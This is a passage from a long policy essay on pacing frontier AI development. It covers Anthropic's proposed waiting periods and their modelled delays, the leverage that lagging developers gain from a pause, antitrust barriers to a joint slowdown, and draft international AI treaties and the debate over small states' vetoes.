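| Delay of the next training run | Anthropic | Nobody's |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Nobody | The other frontier developers, and a way around antitrust law |
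| 60 to 90 day wait | Nobody | Congress and the president |
| Government power to block a model | Nobody, under Amodei's plan | Congress and the president |
| Speed limit that includes China | Nobody | The US and Chinese governments |

The measures that needed nobody else's consent are also the mildest. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how long each would delay the full automation of AI research. The median estimate was about two weeks for the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, and about two months for a 60-to-90-day wait. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thought this last estimate was slightly too low.

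In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures depend on one model of a process nobody has observed. Even so, 126 days is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

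### How a three-month lag gives followers leverage

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

If the leaders are three months (13 weeks) ahead and stop improving their models for six weeks while the followers keep their speed, the gap shrinks to seven weeks, about half of what it was. A 13-week pause would eliminate it.

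Suppose the leaders want to pause for 26 weeks to do safety work but will not give up first place. If they pause alone, they can take at most 13 weeks before the followers catch up. If the followers also pause, the leaders can take all 26, so the followers' consent adds 13 weeks of safety work. In return, the followers can ask for chips, money or access to the leaders' models. The followers also have a good alternative to agreeing, because they can catch up without conceding anything while the leaders pause. The leaders could make refusing less attractive by pausing for a few weeks at a time and resuming if the followers did not join.

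A close rival has even more leverage. If the second company is four weeks behind the first, and only the first pauses for six weeks, the first ends up two weeks behind. Each leading developer's consent to the second step of Amodei's plan is therefore very valuable to the others.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The lag is three months.** Raschka compared public models on general benchmarks, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. In October the research group Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. With a six-month lag, a six-week pause would close less than a quarter of the gap.
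- **The leaders make no progress during the pause.** Anthropic's delay does not fit this, since its research goes on.
- **The followers do not depend on the leaders.** In practice they may copy published methods or train on the leaders' outputs. If half of their progress came from the leaders' new work, they would gain only about three weeks during a six-week pause, leaving a gap of ten. At first, though, they could still learn from what the leaders had already released.

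Critics who fear losing ground to China make a similar calculation. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, spent the day of Amodei's first essay promoting the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

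His answer is to keep export controls on chips, which should preserve or lengthen the lead. A longer lead would give American companies more time to pause and would weaken China's bargaining position. But chips are what China would most likely want in return for accepting a speed limit, so the United States might eventually have to trade away some of the controls.

### Promises that depend on rivals

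Company safety policies had made restraint depend on competitors well before 2026. Anthropic's 2024 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. If OpenAI relaxed its rules in response to a developer with weaker safeguards, Anthropic could then cite two rivals instead of one as grounds for lowering its own.

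In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone and adopted a policy that mentions delaying development if Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its June statement added a different condition, that comparable developers also slow down. The 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to do less if a rival was reckless, whereas in June Anthropic offered to do more if rivals cooperate. But any developer "at or near the frontier" could prevent the pause by refusing. Anthropic has not said whether a company three months behind counts, so it is unclear how many companies could do this.

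The November measures have no such condition. Anthropic will wait 14 days whatever OpenAI does, but it wants a law in place before anyone waits 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests roughly how much speed Anthropic will give up without its rivals' consent.

### Why competitors may not be free to agree

Even if every leading developer wanted to slow down, US antitrust law might forbid them from agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like one of these, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

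The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that other developers pause work on similar models, and that all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, Felstead sees little risk, because there is no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, and a formal pact between the companies is riskiest. The commitments and inspections that would make a pause work are also evidence that the companies made an agreement.

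A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead says a court might be more lenient towards an agreement meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

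On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the rivals' public replies as acceptance, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They seek triple damages and an injunction. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking the government for rules, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Public support for the same idea from several executives is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed pact would be, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against signing one.

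AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

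A pact between leading AI companies could protect their position as well as the public, for example by setting terms that a new competitor could not meet. One expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies could help, perhaps as letters reviewing a specific plan in advance. Companies would learn from such a letter what the federal agencies intended to do, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue.

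Felstead notes that companies are not conspiring when they stop because the law requires it. A statute would therefore solve more of the problem, but Congress would have to agree to pass it.

### Critics who want outside control or a full halt

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would probably earn far less than the engineers they check, and might hope the company would hire them. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

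Anthropic's October terms protect the evaluators' right to publish but give them no power to stop anything. The November essay comes closer to answering Karpf because it proposes a law that would make evaluators mandatory and let the government block a model. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Anthropic decides what to do about its evaluators' findings.

Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States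 was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race, Lifland would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He and Lifland disagree partly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If one or two extra years would be enough, as Amodei suggested in September, American companies could gain some of that time by themselves. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so thinks China's consent is probably essential.

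Häggström also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Nobody else could veto that decision, but Anthropic said in June that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front. In the earlier example of ten developers with independent 2 percent risks, one developer withdrawing would lower the annual chance of disaster only from about 18 percent to 17. Supporters of stopping alone, a strategy they call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", therefore count on the shock to persuade other companies and governments to act.

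## Proposed AI treaties that begin with a few states

Supporters of stopping alone hope the shock would move governments to act. Researchers have already drafted agreements that governments could use. The main designs each start with a few states, without requiring all 193 members of the United Nations to join first, and rely on those states' control of chips, markets or money to bring in others.

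*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the most advanced AI training. Will MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat, a satellite organisation of the 1960s. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries whose AI rules meet its standards. A fourth proposal is for middle powers, such as France and Britain, to start a coalition that any country can join.

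| | US–China halt | Intelsat for AGI | Certified jurisdictions | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join first? | The United States and China | The United States and eight allies | Enough large markets to make certification worth having | In one version, states with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
| Who decides later? | A council of two, each with a veto | Members, by votes based on investment | The certifying body | Versions differ |
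| What do members get? | Monitored AI chips | Profits, votes and advanced chips | Access to each other's markets | Joint bargaining power |
| What happens to outsiders? | They cannot buy chips from members | Those that forgo the largest training runs share the benefits; the rest lose AI trade | Members ban their AI products and may withhold chips | Trade restrictions that grow with the danger |
| How does a member leave? | Twelve months' notice, and it gives up its large chip clusters | The draft has no clause | It loses certification and the market access that comes with it | Unsettled |

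### What the United States and China would run

The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them, so the draft is meant to limit how much people can improve these models rather than to recall them.

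To check the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their capacity, they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether the chips in declared sites were training new models or running old ones. Running old models would stay legal. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory.

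The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence and limits approved training runs to listed techniques, to keep better algorithms from eroding the cap. Intelligence agencies, interviews and protected whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. Enforcing it is harder than counting chips, but MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

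An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It would set the budget, appoint the head of a technical body, and amend the treaty without asking other members. Those members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

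MIRI gives two reasons for keeping this group small. First, no AI agreement can work without the two leading powers, so their control of the council reflects power they already have. Second, AI changes quickly, and the rules can be updated sooner if fewer governments must approve each change. If each council member were independently 90 percent likely to back an urgent change, a council of two would adopt it 81 percent of the time and a council of seven only 48 percent. The draft does allow the council to add members, which may include states with particular leverage over AI, but each new member would also have a veto.

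### Two vetoes at the centre

The council's consensus rule applies to surprise inspections of suspected sites as well as amendments, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. If algorithms improved despite the research ban, either founder could block any reduction in the training cap lasting more than 30 days.

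MIRI answers that the two founders would not depend on the council to catch each other cheating. Each would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. A founder that found the other cheating, or met repeated refusals, could threaten to leave. The vetoes are also a fair defence against loosening the cap, since neither government could relax it alone under pressure from its companies. They are less helpful when the cap needs tightening, because a founder that wanted to delay could behave much as Russia did in the autonomous weapons talks.

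The two founders would also hold vetoes over everyone else. If a British university wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, which would take 1,000 H100s a little over a day, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing.

Members of the International Monetary Fund also agree in advance to be bound by later decisions, but they all have some votes. Under the MIRI draft, most members, including Britain, would have none. In return, they could normally buy chips, while outsiders normally could not. MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, that richer members would help poorer ones with costs, and that members could ban imports of AI services from outside so that unregulated firms did not undercut their own. This is a club in Nordhaus's sense, but it penalizes outsiders by restricting chip sales instead of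 imposing a tariff.

MIRI's draft treaty is more cautious about chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Selling them, even to a member, would require both founders' consent. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If a state pursued superintelligence anyway, the draft would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

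MIRI expects reluctant governments to join once they understand the danger and see the United States and China agree. Seats on the council are also negotiable, and the Netherlands could probably demand one because the chip-equipment maker ASML is based there. A country with no such asset would have to accept the terms or go without chips, and it might comply without regarding the arrangement as legitimate.

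The larger difficulty is getting the founding states to start. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only if both governments see the threat as common. The draft acknowledged that neither did in mid-2025, and suggested beginning with hotlines, joint declarations and notice of large training runs. The September 2026 hotline agreement fits these first steps, but nothing close to a cap has followed.

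### Weighted votes in an American-led body

The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to permit ground stations on their soil. It negotiated first with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks out of the UN, where American officials feared that the Soviet Union would cause delay and that developing countries would insist on one vote each. The founders signed in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project.

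Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the vote and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so it had a permanent veto. But for important decisions it needed the agreement of members with another 12.5 percent. On some matters, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could only delay such a decision.

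The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when its technical lead would probably be smaller. It kept the promise, and from 1973 its share of the votes could not exceed 40 percent. MacAskill and Hadshar see this exchange of early control for later influence as a way to reach agreement quickly. They also point out that the United States might refuse a similar deal for AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

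MacAskill's 2026 plan has nine founders. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 percent to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

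The first of those tests may not restrain the United States at all. Companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the reserved shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. Only the second test would then require it to seek allies' support, and the draft treaty text attached to the plan omits that test. Physical controls would protect the allies better than these voting rules. The leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

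Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A non-member country could stay in good standing by observing the same limit and not attacking members. In return, it would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But 10²⁷ is a thousand times MIRI's cap. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations each. A non-member could therefore build frontier models now and still qualify. The project could lower the threshold, and would have to for the bargain to restrain anyone.

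### A coalition without China

China is the most important state outside the founding group. MacAskill concedes that an American-led project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that excluding it could lead to a race or a conflict. He would invite China to join as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that easier. He prefers the American-led project because he thinks it is more feasible, less vulnerable to Security Council deadlock, and less likely to require concessions to authoritarian governments.

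The satellite precedent is weakest on the risk from rival projects. The Soviet Union set up a rival system in 1971, but it remained small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AGI project could cause the disaster the coalition was trying to avoid. Ryan criticized Amodei's coalition of democracies on the grounds that the nuclear regime was for rivals as well as friends, and that criticism applies to this plan too.

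Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so a coalition of democracies could pause for months but not for years. MacAskill would widen the lead by paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it. Chinese officials could reasonably see this policy as an attempt to win the race and respond by speeding up.

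### Starting with markets or middle powers

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries that regulate civilian AI to an agreed standard. National regulators would oversee the AI projects themselves. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. Enforcing these bans could be a condition of certification, so each new member would enlarge the market closed to outsiders.

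Suppose a country earns 20 a year by exporting AI products and certification would cost it 4. Joining pays once certified countries buy more than a fifth of those exports. The first members would bear the costs before they had much of a market to protect, so a few large economies need to begin the scheme together. The European Union could still start it if the United States were opposed, but American companies supply many of the AI services that European businesses would then have to give up.

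Middle powers have a different reason to organise, because they share the risks of a race between the United States and China but have little influence over it. Under one plan, trade restrictions would take effect once members had a fifth of both world output and world population. On rough current figures, the European Union and Britain produce about a fifth of world output but have only about 6 percent of the world's people. Adding India would take them past both thresholds. India would therefore have strong bargaining power over the terms, though a larger group of other countries could replace it.

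Another plan, from 2026, would move most advanced computing into a few sites under an international organisation. Perhaps 30 percent of its members could together switch off a dangerous project. A minority could therefore impose limits instead of only blocking them. In a body of 50 members, 15 could stop a project even if the other 35 objected. They could also halt a safe project, perhaps to demand something in return.

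Money is an obvious weakness. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that American private investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and that five large American companies were expected to spend over $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. No group of middle powers could match that, but a coalition for restraint needs only enough leverage to impose serious losses on states that race. Critics point out that the United States could pressure the coalition's members one at a time, as it did with the governments that opposed India's nuclear waiver. Supporters reply that members could apply penalties together, share the losses from retaliation, and penalise any member that broke ranks.

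### Who must consent to ending a limit

Finke's July 2026 paper considers, without a mathematical model, when a cap on AI training should be relaxed. It assumes that China and NATO members have signed, that some states with weaker AI capabilities have not, and that nobody can remotely disable another member's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which the whole agreement should end.

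Finke compares seven possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether meeting the condition would show that AI had become safe enough. The others, in order of importance, are how much freedom the condition leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but is little evidence of safety. A year without serious AI accidents would also be weak evidence, and a country could cause an accident to prolong the cap. Progress in safety research and in society's defences scores highest on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure whether there has been enough.

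That is why Finke would leave the conditions to a new organisation during the five-year cap. Members would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

The MIRI draft and Finke's plan give the power to hold out to different parties. In the MIRI draft, the cap has no end date and both founders must agree to loosen it, so the more cautious of the two can keep it in place. Under Finke's plan, the cap lapses unless members agree to continue, so the most impatient member can end it by refusing. As a remedy, Finke suggests naming in advance a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase.

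The two also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let members leave on four months' notice so that they can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI treats the departing member as the main danger, so it wants a year's notice and the removal of that member's chips. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The choice of withdrawal rule therefore depends on how many states could build it.

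### Do a few states still control the inputs?

In 2025 there was a strong case that a few states controlled the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designed most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan made about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML sold the machines needed to print them, and two South Korean companies and one American one dominated the market for the special memory that AI chips use. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country that could not buy new ones would slowly lose computing capacity. MIRI concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined a treaty, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make leading AI hardware.

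The conclusion depends on China being part of the agreement. China makes some notable AI chips and is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, although MIRI calls its progress slow. Smugglers had probably also brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country by late 2025. These facts would be a serious problem for an agreement that excludes China, but they hardly threaten one that it has helped to lead.

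Suppose chips are worth 5 to a country with no frontier developer, and the burden of the coalition's limits and inspections is 2. If the country can't get chips elsewhere, it gains 3 by joining. If China will sell it slightly worse chips, worth 4, with no conditions, it gains 4 by staying out. Any scheme that rewards members with chips, including Pax Silica if it ever required restraint, would lose much of its appeal once a second supplier could meet demand.

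Open-weight models weaken control even where the chips are secure. Raschka estimated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, and no treaty can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Outsiders would still need chips to run it at scale, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

This matters more now than when MIRI wrote its draft. The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence much. A year later, Amodei argued for a slowdown because AI was increasingly building its successors. The draft says that once models can automate much of AI research, governments have to control how people run them as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections.

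Finally, the size of cluster that inspectors have to find keeps shrinking. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, its threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years to give the same protection. The first of those years has already passed without a research ban. Each further year would add countries, companies and eventually individuals that could break a cap, so the founders would need the consent, or the chips, of more parties.

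## Should small states keep a veto?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, Britain, Barbados and almost every other member would have to follow limits that only the United States and China could change. A government invited to join on those terms could reasonably ask what would protect it from the two founders.

### Where sovereign equality comes from

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that nations are equal regardless of their strength: "a small republic is no less a sovereign state than the most powerful kingdom." He reasoned that people are naturally equal, and that nations, as groups of people living alongside one another with no common ruler, must be equal too.

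Article 2(1) of the UN Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Yet the Charter also gave five states permanent seats on the Security Council, each with a veto. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Australia moved to narrow that veto and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The large powers had made clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto. *The Laws That Rule Us* (Koskenniemi, 2025) begins with the historian Perry Anderson's charge that modern international law has served Western, and above all American, dominance behind the language of sovereign equality.

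In law, the principle means that other states cannot bind a state to a treaty without its consent. It does not oblige anyone to sell that state chips, or entitle the state to stop other states from making a treaty. A veto inside a treaty body gives a state more than the principle does, so defenders of the veto need further arguments.

### What a veto does for a weak state

Weak states have good reason to fear terms that strong ones write for their own benefit. A cap on AI training adopted today would let American and Chinese companies keep the models they have already trained, while other countries promised not to catch up. In its Havana declaration of September 2023, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies. It also said that states dominant in information technology should not use it to hold back others' development. The declaration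 did not discuss training caps, but its complaint would apply to a cap enforced by restricting chip sales.

Many countries have had little part in writing AI rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes a system in which only a few states take part continuously. If a treaty needed the other states' consent, the countries drafting it would have to involve them.

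A veto can also force the winners to compensate the losers, as it did for the tenth state in the earlier example. A country that could no longer buy enough chips under a cap might ask for reserved computing time or access to a leading model in return for its consent. African governments indicated what they would value in April 2025, when they adopted a declaration in Kigali proposing a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

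Requiring consent may also reveal why members object to a measure and how badly it would hurt them, which a vote count alone doesn't show. Ryan points out that many developing countries are among the most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, because their hospitals could not cope with a large outbreak and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. They might warn, for example, that restricting access to the most capable models would also take away tools they need to find flaws in their own networks.

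These benefits shrink if strong states can leave and form a separate agreement. Developing countries could block consensus in the Uruguay Round, but they still accepted patent and copyright rules that many of them had resisted. The United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to both markets. An AI coalition could similarly limit access to chips for countries that refuse its terms. Compensation also rewards governments that overstate their losses.

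### Two refusals under one rule in Antalya

The UN climate talks of November 2026, known as COP31, tested the veto. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus and normally cannot vote when it fails, which The Energy Mix calls unusual. The meeting in Antalya ended on 22 November, two days late, without the "Antalya pact", the political agreement that joint presidents Turkey and Australia had proposed.

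Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers opposed any language on moving away from fossil fuels and wanted the text to mention carbon capture, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026). Chris Bowen, the Australian minister leading the negotiations, said the European Union had insisted on the fossil fuel wording while Saudi Arabia said "these words must be out". Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026) adds that the final draft omitted the wording and gave carbon capture a scale and a deadline. The draft still recalled, "in its entirety", a 2023 decision that contained the omitted wording.

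The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize then refused the pact (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #6*, 2026). The Marshall Islands' negotiator, Kathy Jetn̄il-Kijiner, said accepting it would be "a betrayal to the Marshallese people". She also complained that her country had been offered "next to nothing" over two weeks while its need for finance grew (Ledua, *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31*, 2026). Small developing states regarded carbon capture as costly, unproven at large scale and likely to prolong oil and gas production, so restoring the words "fossil fuels" would have met only part of their objection.

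Consensus therefore spared Saudi Arabia from endorsing a move away from its main export, and the Marshall Islands from endorsing a technology it distrusted. But without an agreement, oil producers can keep selling oil while the sea keeps rising around the Marshall Islands, whose veto could not cut anyone's emissions. Similarly, a small state worried about AI could refuse a weak treaty, but others could still train the model it feared without its consent.

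Some of the states that refused the pact want to give up the veto they used. Before the final session, Panama asked in a letter for decisions by simple majority when consensus fails, and threatened to object to any outcome that did not reform the rules. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, complained that a small group of states was blocking progress for the rest. According to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), Tuvalu wanted the conference to examine voting options. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 that the convention be amended to allow votes, and the parties set that proposal aside again on the opening day. If consensus failed, three-quarters of the parties voting could adopt such an amendment, but it would bind only those that accepted it.

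Majority voting might not have helped small states such as Panama and the Marshall Islands. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the collapse on the EU's threat to walk out. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely partly on unnamed sources. By their account, the EU said 130 countries supported including a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support it. They also report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its faults. If this is accurate, a simple majority might have adopted it over the objections of Panama and the Marshall Islands. If the EU's count was right, a majority could have adopted stronger language over Saudi objections.

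Consensus also depends on a chair who respects it. Panama, Uruguay and several other countries protested at the 2025 climate talks in Brazil that the chair had declared a decision on adaptation adopted despite their objections, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

States that wanted to do more could still act without the rest. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed up in Antalya to a target for electricity's share of energy use by 2035. For AI, the Paris Declaration's signatories have similarly gone ahead with shared evaluations.

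### The case against requiring consent

In *Against Consent* (2012), the American legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that international law gives consent too much weight. If any state can object to a change, only changes that benefit every affected state will pass. The law stays as it is even when a change would do far more good than harm. Guzman accepts that consent has an important role, but thinks governments cannot address the world's greatest problems without overcoming the obstacle it creates. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, requiring consent keeps external costs low but makes decision-making costs very high.

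A rule made without consent can still fail if states ignore it. Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, distinguishes a participation deficit, when too few states accept a rule, from a compliance deficit, when too few obey it. Bringing in unwilling states usually reduces the participation deficit but increases the compliance deficit. Helfer makes an exception for problems in which each state does best by complying, whatever the others do. Governments can then expect states to keep a rule even if it was adopted without everyone's consent. A ban on giving dangerous AI models to terrorists might qualify, because almost every government fears terrorists at home, but a training cap would not if a government expected to gain from breaking it.

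*From Consent to Consultation* (Krisch, 2013), apparently an early version of the article *The Decay of Consent*, discusses the challenge to consent as the basis of international law. The legal scholar Nico Krisch looked at what governments do when formal law fails to produce the cooperation they need. They may turn to informal bodies that do not need every state's agreement. Benvenisti and Downs's *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* notes Krisch's concern that these bodies make global governance more hierarchical. Small states could then keep a veto in a forum that powerful states no longer use. Pax Silica already lets the United States and its partners discuss chip supplies without a UN vote.

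Another objection is that vetoes belong to governments, which may not speak for their people. Ginsburg writes in *Authoritarian International Law?* that authoritarian governments tend to favour looser cooperation and rules that help their regimes survive. A ruler who used AI to watch opponents could invoke sovereignty to block a limit on it, and those opponents would have no say. Vattel derived the equality of nations from the equality of people, but even among democracies, equal vetoes give people very unequal influence. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion. Majority voting with one vote per government has the same flaw, so this objection better supports involving parliaments and the public.

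Defenders of consent also tend to treat the absence of a rule as neutral, even though people in countries with no developers never agreed to the risks that developers elsewhere create for them. If limits on AI need their government's consent and dangerous training does not, the consent rule protects them from unwanted limits but not from the risks of that training.

A small state can argue that the losses from a limit are certain, while the size of the danger is disputed. This is a fair objection to a particular limit, but it does not justify letting one government decide for everyone, because whether the limit passes or fails, some people will have to live with a result they did not choose.

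### Rules that fifteen states made for everyone

The UN Security Council has made general rules for all states without asking each of them to consent. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the 11 September attacks, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Much of this came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, so about 185 UN members were now bound by duties they had not yet accepted by treaty.

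Few governments objected so soon after the attacks, though Costa Rica remarked that the council had for the first time legislated for the rest of the world. Critics later pointed out that the resolution had no end date and did not define terrorism, so governments could use the laws it required against political opponents. In 2003 the council told states that their measures against terrorism had to respect human rights.

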